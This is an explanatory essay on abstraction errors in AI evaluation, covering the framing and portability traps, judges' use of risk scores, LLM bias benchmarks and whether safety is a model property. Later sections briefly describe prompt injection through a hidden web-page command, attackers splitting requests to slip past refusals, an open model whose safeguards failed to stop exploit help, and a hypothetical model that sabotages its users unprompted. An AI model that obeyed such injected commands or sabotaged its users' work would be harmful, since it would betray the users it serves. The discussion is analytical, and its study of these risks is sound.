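# The framing trap and other abstraction errors in assessing AI models

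## What is the framing trap?

In computer science, abstraction means describing a thing only by its inputs and outputs, leaving out its internal workings and its surroundings. A programmer can use a sorting routine to alphabetize a list without knowing how the routine works, and whoever wrote it didn't need to know whether the list would contain patients or spare parts. Nobody could build large software without abstraction, because no one can keep all of it in mind at once. Machine learning depends on abstraction too. The same method for sorting cases into two classes can be used for loan applicants and criminal defendants, because in both cases it takes in a table of data and outputs a prediction.

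During the 2010s, a research field developed around making such predictions fair. Most researchers in it defined fairness in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, then trained or adjusted the model to meet that definition. ("Model" here means the trained program, without the software, users and rules around it.) In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this is a mistake, because fairness is a property of whole systems such as employment or criminal justice, and the model is only one part of such a system. They call these sociotechnical systems, meaning people, institutions and technology that together produce an outcome. It is an abstraction error to attribute to the technical part a property that only the whole system can have.

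"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", which draws on law, computer science and sociology, names five traps that result from abstraction errors. The most basic is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system over which a criterion such as fairness is meant to hold. The other four are the portability trap (assuming that a solution built for one social context will work in another), the formalism trap (treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness), the ripple effect trap (overlooking how a new tool changes the system it enters) and the solutionism trap (failing to consider whether the best solution involves technology).

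### Three frames

A frame is the boundary between what an evaluation examines and what it takes as given. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames, each wider than the last.

The narrowest frame is the algorithmic frame. Someone has already chosen how to represent the data and which outcome to use as the label, often just because certain records were available, and evaluators working in this frame don't question those choices. They examine only how the output relates to the input, meaning how accurately the model reproduces its training labels and how well it does on new cases from the same distribution. They treat accuracy as an end-to-end property, judged by comparing what enters the whole system with what leaves it. Fairness cannot be defined in this frame, because the only aim is to capture the link between data and label, without distinguishing an error about one person from an error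 about another.

The data frame includes the inputs and outputs in the system, so an evaluator can now ask which groups the data cover, what the label really measures, and whether a different choice of either would change the results for one group. Most fairness research happens at this level. Some researchers remove bias from the data before training, while others add a fairness condition to the training objective. These methods can offer formal guarantees, for instance that the difference between two groups' rates of high scores will stay under a set limit. Selbst and colleagues consider this frame broader, but still an attempt to resolve bias mathematically without the larger context.

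The sociotechnical frame includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output, so the evaluator has to model their decisions too. Fairness can again be an end-to-end property, this time of a system whose output is what happens to someone.

### The pretrial example

The paper's main example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on their own recognizance (a promise to return, with no money down), set bail, or detain them. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment, a score computed from past records that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and sometimes how likely they are to commit a new crime before trial. The tool produces only this score, but people judge the court's fairness by its decisions to release, set bail or detain. Movva (2021) similarly argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that even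 if a developer shows that a tool predicts equally well across groups, a gap remains between the prediction and the arraignment decision, because risk is only a proxy for the outcome.

Suppose the tool's maker guarantees that using certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity in treatment from exceeding a set percentage. This assumes that the judge follows the tool's recommendations. If the judge follows them only some of the time, the effective threshold shifts and the guarantee weakens. Selbst and colleagues warn that the guarantee may no longer be valid at all if the judge departs from the recommendations more readily in some kinds of cases than in others.

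Suppose there are two groups of defendants, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. The tool flags 200 people in each group as high risk, and the judge detains all of them. The judge also detains 40 unflagged defendants in group A and 120 in group B. In total, the judge detains 240 people in group A and 320 in group B, or 24% and 32%. An auditor who examined only the tool would find no disparity, because it flags 20% of each group.

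In general, if the tool flags a share *f* of a group, and the judge detains a share *p* of the flagged and a share *q* of the rest, the group's detention rate is *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*. An audit of the tool covers only *f*. In the constructed case, *f* is 0.2 and *p* is 1 for both groups. The whole eight-point gap comes from *q*, which is 0.05 for group A and 0.15 for group B.

The argument has two limits. First, if judges detained everyone the tool flagged and no one else, *p* would be 1 and *q* would be 0 everywhere, and the court's gap would equal the tool's. How much the framing trap matters in practice therefore depends on how often judges depart from the score, and for whom. Second, the eight-point disparity is not necessarily an injustice, because the judge may have known something about those 120 people that the tool did not. Checking this requires the judge's reasons, which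 an audit of the tool does not include.

### What judges do with the scores

Selbst and colleagues had a little evidence on this when they wrote. Citing Megan Stevenson's study of pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), they note that judges do not consistently take the recommendations into account and may use a new score differently from one they see every day. Movva also notes that Kentucky judges did not always use the scores and used them in differing ways when they did.

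Much better evidence has since come from Virginia, where Stevenson studied sentencing with the economist Jennifer Doleac. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to divert many low-risk offenders from jail or prison. Judges kept the final say. The guidelines recommended diversion only for people who scored below a cutoff, so one can compare nearly identical people just on either side of it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore affected sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people it marked for diversion.

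Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, they found no robust drop in reoffending, and judges appeared to rely on the score less over time. Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and continued to do so. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges complied fully, the rise was 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret these systematic departures from the score as a sign that judges were pursuing objectives other than the tool's.

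The findings on race resemble the constructed case. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed the sentencing gap between black and white defendants, though their margins of error allow for a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. In the courts where judges responded to the score most, the gap grew. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores, which no audit of the score could have detected.

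Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders was designed only to authorize longer sentences, for those with high scores, but sentences for sex offenders fell on net after its adoption. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that a low score gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to the assessment if a lightly sentenced offender committed another crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) offers some support for the general idea. It draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and describes their use of risk scores as strategic.

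Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment give the clearest evidence of how judges make decisions. The assessment uses nine inputs, eight about criminal history plus age, and excludes race and gender. It produces scores for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime, which a local formula converts into a recommendation. The first trial was in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 of these cases. The second trial was in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from a file, without a hearing or anyone arguing for either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues,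 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there.

The table compares the judges' decisions with the recommendations, as shares of all cases. "Harsher" means the judge required cash bail where the instrument recommended release without it, and "more lenient" means the reverse. The agreement figures and the Utah arithmetic below the table are derived from the shares the two teams report.

| | Dane County, assessment withheld | Dane County, assessment shown | Utah, assessment withheld | Utah, assessment shown |
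|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Judges who saw the assessment agreed with it more often, by about six percentage points in both places. The effect was real but small compared with the disagreement that remained. The direction of that disagreement differed between the two places. In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. In Utah, when the assessment favored release, judges set cash bail in roughly four out of five cases if they had not seen it and in about 72% if they had.

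The assessment also did not make decisions in Dane County more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake when a judge requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or releases someone who would not have. The rate of these mistakes was the same with and without the assessment. Following the assessment's recommendation in every case would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily.

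Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They note that the null result in Dane County held across race and gender. They also stress how much judges differ, citing a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues. Some of those judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. All of these findings may not extend to more accurate tools, because most instruments in use are simple statistical scores, closer to a points table than to modern machine learning. Judges might defer more to a more accurate tool.

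The evidence supports Selbst and colleagues' central claim. Nobody could have predicted from the score alone that Virginia's sex offenders would get shorter sentences, or that Utah's judges would override most recommendations of release. Their more specific worries have less support. They raise the possibility of automation bias, in which people defer too readily to a machine, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of it in the courts. Human discretion also doesn't reliably make a fair tool unfair, since Virginia's judges used theirs to protect young defendants from the score's effects.

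Outside the courts, a field experiment in child protection supports the same conclusion. Agency workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate, and they have historically investigated Black families more often. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that giving workers an algorithm's risk score reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children, although the size of the reduction and the power to detect it varied with the statistical specification. This result is evidence against pessimism about giving people such tools, but it is consistent with the framing argument, since the researchers found the improvement by measuring what workers did with the score.

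### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues propose a remedy that the sociologist John Law called heterogeneous engineering. The designer considers what the machines and the people around them will do as parts of one system. The frame then includes incentives, institutions and habits of decision as well as code, though the designer does not try to engineer the judge. Their example is the cell phone, which looks self-contained but is useless without chargers, networks, regulators and somebody to call. In the bail case, a designer would state which decision the fairness criterion covers (detain or release, rather than dangerous or not) and, before full deployment, would run a pilot to learn whether judges follow the score.

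Abstraction is useful because it leaves things out, and a model of every person and institution that touches the tool would lose that benefit. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" therefore recommends drawing a boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, which it says will "give better results while still enabling some tractability on the problem." It also recommends that evaluators make clear which parts of the system they examined, so that others know how far a fairness guarantee extends.

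This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much of the surrounding system to include. If the evaluation includes the judge, the output becomes a bail decision, which can still differ from what happens to the defendant. As Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, some people in Dane County pay their cash bail and go home, while others whom the judge has released stay in jail because immigration officials or other authorities have asked to hold them. A judge could set identical bail for two groups, and the poorer group would spend more nights in jail. Both randomized trials nonetheless evaluate the judge's decision.

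It is just as unclear where the system begins. Movva argues that arrest records describe how police deal with different groups and should not be treated as fixed facts about individuals. On that view, an evaluator who includes the judge but leaves out the police still falls into the framing trap, only at an earlier step. Even the limits of the technical part are unclear. The Public Safety Assessment produces its scores in the same way everywhere, but the formula that turns them into a recommendation reflects each jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk. That formula could equally well be classed as software or as local policy.

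These choices affect the verdict. In the constructed case, the two groups fare equally at one boundary and eight points apart at the next. Widening the boundary again to include who can pay or whom the police stop could increase the gap or close it. Whoever sets the boundary therefore has some power over the verdict. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) examine this power and urge policymakers and designers to attend to the political conditions that shape design.

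A natural rule is to stop adding elements when the answer no longer changes, but this saves little work, because an evaluator usually has to measure an element to find out whether it changes the answer. Guessing an element's effect from another court's data is risky. Someone who used figures from Dane County to predict how judges in Utah would behave would have expected them to be more lenient than the instrument, but they were far harsher.

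## Why can a model judged fair in one place fail in another?

Judges in Wisconsin and Utah used the same risk assessment but departed from it in opposite directions. Assuming that a fairness finding from one state would hold in the other is an example of the portability trap. The trap can involve contexts as different as hiring and bail, but Selbst and colleagues argue that even two court jurisdictions may have such different local concerns about fairness that a tool does not transfer well between them.

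### Why one tool seems to fit everywhere

Programmers learn early to write code that others can reuse, and they tend to consider it more skillful and elegant. Machine learning makes reuse especially easy because its practitioners sort problems by task, such as classification (predicting a category) or regression (predicting a number). A better classification algorithm therefore looks like an advance for courts, banks and employers at once.

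*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) gives the example of scikit-learn, a popular programming library. A programmer can train a classifier with two short lines of code, and can use much the same lines to look for tumors in lung x-rays or to read handwritten letters. The programmer still has to check that the data are correct and suit the purpose.

Fairness researchers also designed their methods for reuse. Their adjustments to data and training objectives are meant to work with many models, and one team built a "fair wrapper" that goes around any classifier. These methods all rely on assumptions about the world, for instance that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter, or that groups are on the whole alike with respect to the task. Such an assumption can be true of one city's records but not another's, and the code will run without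 errors either way.

Selbst and colleagues see a dilemma here. If a designer avoids the framing trap by modeling how local judges behave, using only assumptions that are true of that court, the tool fits that court well but for the same reason no longer fits anywhere else. Designers who want fairness therefore have to work against their own training.

The paper's main example of a failed transfer comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had worked to different standards for electrical connections and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich used the word "script" for the expectations about use that designers build into a product. A script works only when the people and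 equipment around the product are the ones the designer had in mind. For software labeled "fair", the script is that running it will produce fair outcomes, and the label encourages others to adopt the code without checking whether that is still true.

Akrich's case of light bulbs in West Africa shows that moving a technology to a new context takes local work, and that the original engineers may not know what that work is. The bulbs do work there once someone has sorted out the wiring and billing, so the case doesn't support the conclusion by Selbst and colleagues that a move to a new context will always disrupt a technology's intended outcomes.

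### What statistics can adjust

Suppose a court uses a test to flag defendants who will miss a hearing. The test catches 90% of those who will, and wrongly flags 5% of those who won't. In a county where 20% of defendants would miss a hearing, 1,000 defendants include 200 true cases, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 40 of the other 800, so 180 of the 220 flags, or 82%, are right. In a county where only 2% would miss a hearing, the test flags 18 of the 20 true cases and 49 of the other 980. Only 27% of those flags are right, although the test's error rates are the same in both counties.

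This difference is easy to correct. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. In the first county the odds go from 1:4 to 18:4, and in the second from 1:49 to 18:49. Anyone who knows the local share of true cases can do this calculation. Domain adaptation and transfer learning are more general methods for adjusting a model built on one place's data for use in another. They can also help if the 90% and the 5% change, but then they need data from the new place or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

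Selbst and colleagues grant that these methods provide some portability. But they object that the methods treat context only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels, meaning how often each combination of recorded facts and outcomes occurs. They consider this "not sufficiently expressive" to capture how much social contexts differ.

If both counties instead had the same 20% share of true cases and statistically identical records, domain adaptation would have nothing to correct. But if one county responded to a flag with a reminder letter and the other with detention, 40 mistaken flags in each would mean 40 unnecessary letters in the first and 40 people needlessly jailed in the second.

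A defender of formal methods could reply that decision theory can account for the difference by weighing the harm of each kind of error. In standard decision theory, a court should act on a flag when the probability of a missed hearing exceeds *C* / (*C* + *M*), where *C* is the harm of acting on someone who would have come and *M* is the harm of not acting on someone who would not. If a missed hearing is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary letter, the court should send a letter at any probability above 1%. If an unnecessary detention is nine times as bad as a missed hearing, detention requires a probability above 90%. A flagged defendant with an 82% chance of missing the hearing should therefore get a letter but not go to jail.

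So mathematics can represent the difference between the counties. But records of defendants don't contain the figure of nine, because it is a judgment about how bad it is to jail someone needlessly. How a county responds to a flag also changes its later data. A letter may bring in someone who would have forgotten the hearing, and a person in jail has no chance to miss one, so no one can tell from the detaining county's records which flags were mistaken. Selbst and colleagues are right about domain adaptation as they describe it, but their claim would be too strong if extended to all formal methods.

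### The other three traps

How much weight to give the harm of detention is a question about values, and treating such questions as settled by a formula is the formalism trap. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons why no formula captures the full meaning of fairness. Fairness is partly procedural: firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. It is contextual, because people draw distinctions all the time and you have to know a society to tell which ones are wrongful. It is also contestable, because laws and norms change, and writing one version into code means taking a side. Nor can mathematics alone determine which fairness formula is right. When journalists at ProPublica objected that the COMPAS risk score had unequal error rates across groups, its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally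 accurate for each group. Which errors matter more depends on the setting. In a résumé screen, a wrongly rejected candidate loses the chance at the job, while a wrongly accepted one gives the employer a little extra work. In criminal justice, wrongly rating someone as high risk can keep them locked up.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to account for how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it, as when Virginia's judges changed their sentencing of sex offenders. The 2019 paper cites a study of two hospitals that introduced CT scanners, where radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results. People also react to being measured. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked, for instance, how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and arrestees could plausibly give a false answer. A score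 can also change an institution's aims. Risk scores at sentencing measure dangerousness, which bears on only one of at least seven recognized purposes of punishment, and judges who see these scores every day may come to give less weight to rehabilitation or deterrence.

Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they overlook that the best answer may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds more of its surroundings never asks whether to build the model at all. Selbst and colleagues argue that modeling is likely to fail, however much the team adds, when people still disagree about what fairness requires, and also when the social system is too complex to model or depends on things nobody can measure. In the bail case, a jurisdiction could release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default, which would make a risk score unnecessary for them.

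Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers check the five traps in roughly the reverse of the order in which the paper presents them:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all? (solutionism)
2. Will it affect its surroundings predictably, so that the problem it solves stays the same? (ripple effect)
3. Can it accommodate fairness as procedural, contextual and contestable? (formalism)
4. Does it fit the actual context in which people will use it? (portability)
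5. Does the frame include the relevant people as well as the data? (framing)

The order makes sense because a team that decides against building a tool has no need to model the judge. A designer may reasonably stop at any step. The second question is the hardest to answer before a pilot. Sometimes the first question is already settled, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk assessment for sentencing.

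### Bias scores for language models

Large language models are the extreme case of portability, since people use the same model for bedtime stories and legal research. Developers commonly test these models for bias with short, artificial prompts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether results on these "trick tests" predict bias in more realistic tasks. They called evaluations based on such tasks RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

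The researchers compared seven models, three versions of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM, on gender stereotypes about 40 occupations, half employing mostly women and half mostly men. The first decontextualized test was a pronoun puzzle, in which the model works out whether "he" or "she" refers to the physician or the secretary. The other two were scores from a sentence completion, in which the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is" and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary product users, and practice paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task and counted the pronouns.

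For the published version, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) dropped the pronoun puzzle and scored the sentence completion in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between the genders, in either direction. Skew is the average lean toward men. Stereotype is the average lean toward whichever gender dominates the occupation. The choice of score matters because a model that always picked the dominant gender, making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man, would get the worst possible scores for neutrality and stereotype but a perfect zero for skew.

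The table gives the rank correlations between sentence completion and each writing task. A value of 1 means the seven models rank in the same order on both, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the sentence completion test and the writing tasks is 0.12. Among the three Llama-2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on every metric in the sentence completion test. It was also the least biased in three of the nine comparisons with writing tasks, which is the result expected from picking a model at random. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the test was not the least biased in any of the nine comparisons. The writing tasks did not predict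 each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. The researchers could include two more models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, in those correlations.

With seven models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So the results rule out a test that reliably picks the best model, but not one that is moderately informative. Lum and colleagues also caution that nobody has validated their writing tasks as realistic, and that they did not measure effects on children or students. A teacher choosing a model would still need to test it on the lessons it would be used for.

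*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a newer study that covers many more uses, tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine areas, including medicine, law, hiring and education. It concluded that low bias in one area does not predict low bias in another. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on each dataset, with higher scores meaning less bias. The table shows this pattern in four of the datasets. The last column is BBQ, a widely used benchmark of short questions that invite stereotyped answers, and the sort of test that Lum and colleagues criticize.

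| | Clinical questions | Human rights cases | Résumé screening | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Llama 1B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

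The ranking of the models nearly reverses between clinical questions and human rights cases, with a rank correlation of −0.86. The correlation is 0.83 between BBQ, the standard benchmark, and résumé screening, but this mostly reflects the gap between the three small Llama models and the other five. Among those five, the correlation drops to 0.24.

Some of the variation has little to do with social context. The Llama models probably look fair on human rights cases because they perform so badly on them. They scored 12% to 25% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 46% to 60% for the four commercial models, and a model that performs badly for nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. Llama 3B scored only 0.20 on one mental health dataset, largely because it refused more than 6,200 prompts and the scoring counted the empty answers as unfair. The refusals were not neutral,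 though, since words such as "teenager" triggered them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.62 on one medical dataset and 0.08 on another, but the datasets measure different things. One varies the patient's gender and ethnicity, while the other adds cues that can lead to common reasoning errors.

Flaws in the tests could also make their results disagree. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), many widely used bias benchmarks represent groups unevenly and have problems with their labels and scoring, which limits how far their results generalize. The two studies give a buyer good reason not to rely on a bias score from a different task. They are weaker evidence that fairness itself differs between contexts, because the models, tasks and metrics all varied along with the setting.

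### Can evidence about fairness accumulate?

The most serious objection to the portability argument is that if every context were unique, results from one would not be evidence about another, and researchers would have to start over in each courthouse. The closest Selbst and colleagues come to answering it is their advice that researchers state the contextual limits of their results and describe the intended uses of their code. Even specialists who never work with a court or an employer can follow this advice.

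Stating a tool's limits helps, but a court in Utah cannot tell from a note that the tool was "tested in Dane County" which of that county's features mattered. As the flag example suggests, results are more useful when reported in parts. One county's estimate of how many true cases the test catches may be good evidence for another, but each county needs to count its own share of true cases and decide what happens after a flag. Researchers can then gather evidence about each part separately, though only for the differences that someone has thought to list.

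Researchers have not always been clear about what counts as social context. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) note that researchers use phrases such as "sociotechnical puzzle", which comes from the 2019 paper, and "the broader context" interchangeably. They take this as a sign that the field doesn't know what social context is, and argue that the vagueness encourages designers to leave it out.

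Martin and colleagues propose treating society as a complex adaptive system, one whose parts keep adjusting to each other so that nobody can predict the whole from the parts. Its elements are agents (such as people and organizations), precepts (the beliefs, aims and stereotypes that drive agents) and artifacts (the things agents produce, such as laws, data and software). They focus mostly on causal theories, which are people's beliefs about what causes a problem. A product team that thinks defendants miss court because they are irresponsible will build a different tool from one that thinks they can't get time off work. Since every such theory is incomplete, the team should work out a shared one with the people the product will affect, using diagrams that include feedback loops and delays. This approach gives designers a starting point, but its three categories are so broad that they cover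 almost anything in a society.

Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, have since approached the problem through the law, with Kumar. Their paper *Deconstructing Design Decisions* argues that an abstraction also divides responsibility for failures. A coffee machine's manufacturer is to blame if the heating element is faulty, but the owner is to blame for pouring in foul water. Where the designer draws the boundary determines who is responsible for which problems, and designers usually draw it for efficiency, profit or ease of reuse, without liability in mind. The paper argues that courts should not simply accept the designer's boundary.

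Face recognition is one example. An amusement park that uses it to admit visitors has to cope with silly hats and face paint. A bank can demand a carefully positioned photograph and a very close match, because a customer it fails to recognize can enter a PIN. Airport security can check the face against a boarding pass. Because designers left these uses outside the system's boundary, people think of one technology with three applications, when they might otherwise think of three different technologies. A good result in one place then seems to be evidence about the others.

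The argument has practical consequences in American discrimination law. When a hiring tool rejects one group disproportionately, the employer can defend it as a business necessity, and the applicant can respond that a less discriminatory alternative was available. An employer who bought the tool ready-made will say it could only accept the product as sold or not buy it. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar imagine a vendor with two hiring products, "Los Angeles" and "Salt Lake City". If a Los Angeles company bought the Salt Lake City version because it was cheaper, a court would want evidence that the two were equivalent. An employer who buys a generic "hiring algorithm" also assumes that local demographics make no difference. Selbst and his colleagues suggest that a court could, in suitable cases, require the employer to prove that assumption.

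## Can a model be certified safe apart from its use?

Critics of AI safety testing make an argument much like the one Selbst and colleagues made about fairness. Before releasing a language model, its developer typically asks it for weapons instructions or malicious code, tries to trick it into complying, and records how often it refuses. Customers then build products on the model that the developer knows little about. The argument against treating the test results as a safety certificate has two premises and a conclusion:

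1. How much harm a deployed AI system does depends on the model, its scaffold and its deployment context.
2. A model-level evaluation, which tests a model's responses to set inputs outside any particular deployment, gives evidence only about the model.
3. So a model-level evaluation cannot certify that the deployed system is safe.

The scaffold is the software around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and method for dividing a task into steps. The deployment context is who uses the system, for what task and under whose oversight. A coding assistant and a companion app for teenagers can run the same model with different scaffolds in different contexts.

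### Safety as a property of whole systems

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to AI safety. They say researchers risk the framing trap whenever they draw a "bounding box" around the system they study, and the portability trap when they reuse the box elsewhere. Their example of a wide box is aerospace, where engineers need to understand flight-deck procedures, air traffic control and regulation. But the paper is mainly about how to train graduate students, and it mostly asserts the parallel between fairness and safety, with little argument for it.

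A fuller argument comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and power plants. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. In this tradition, safety is an emergent property, meaning one that is simple to describe for a whole system but awkward or impossible to describe for its parts. A traffic jam is emergent because no single car has one. Safety is emergent because interactions between parts can cause an accident even when every part meets its specification.

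Suppose a model gives drug doses in milligrams per day, but a hospital's order form treats those numbers as milligrams per dose. A patient who takes the drug four times a day would get four times the intended amount. Yet the model and the form both meet their own specifications, so an inspector who tested them separately would pass both. Kroll and colleagues therefore regard benchmark scores for bias, safety or alignment as facts about a component, and consider good scores necessary but not enough to establish safety.

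They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a safety record that did not transfer. Boeing added a new flight control subsystem and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The 737 MAX version differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the aviation regulator.

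The crashes are good evidence against carrying a safety record from one aircraft to another, but they did involve a failed part. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, faulty data from a single sensor caused the subsystem to force both planes into repeated nose dives. A better test of the subsystem might have caught that weakness, but only if the testers had known what it would be connected to.

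### Phishing and the missing context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known version of the argument for AI. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to lure them into opening a malicious page or file. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Nothing in that text is malicious. The harm is in the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defenses are outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

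Similarly, an adversary spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

The essay's title is broader than its thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also make exceptions for content that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorized.

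They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. In their correction, they note that many developers make their models refuse all nude images and call this a worthwhile tradeoff. A model that never produces nude images produces none without consent either, in any deployment. Safety at the model level is therefore possible even when context is missing, but the model has to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. That loss is much greater for emails than for nude images.

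Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, divide the cases by where the harm lies. Sometimes it lies in the output, which a model can learn not to produce. But when a model acts as an agent, for instance by moving money or deleting records, the harm depends on whether the user granted the authority the action uses. A command to delete an account is the same text whether the account's owner asked for it or a stranger hid the request in a web page the agent was reading. The line is harder to draw than Li and Zhao suggest, because they class disinformation as harm in the output, equally bad whoever asked for it, and this doesn't fit the case of the accurate news summaries.

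Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to make blanket statements ruling out either. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they say that aligning models is not useless. O'Keefe is discussing where to intervene, and a measure can make a model safer without certifying it as safe for every use.

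Readers of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, raised a sharper objection. One complained that the essay conflates the claim that "model properties are not enough" to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a safety problem at all. Another asked about a model that does something malicious unprompted. A model that sabotaged its users' work whatever the task would be unsafe in almost any deployment, and a test of the model alone could reveal this. It is therefore easier to show that a model is unsafe by testing it alone than to show that it is safe.

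Some of the essay's factual premises have held up better than others. Attackers can still withhold context in late 2026. An agent that opens web pages and runs code may encounter more of a scheme than a chatbot would, but an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces. A company hosting a model can also still review an account's whole history, which is easier than judging each request alone.

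The essay's low estimate of the cyber risk from open models now looks doubtful. It said that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, added little to the existing risk from automated searches for software flaws. In 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks but set a new high for open-weight models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

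The biology premise was that information about pathogens is already available online and the hard part is the laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticized OpenAI for testing only whether models help people find information, not whether they help people obtain equipment and materials. Models have become far more capable since, so the premise needs new evidence before anyone relies on it.

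### A formal version

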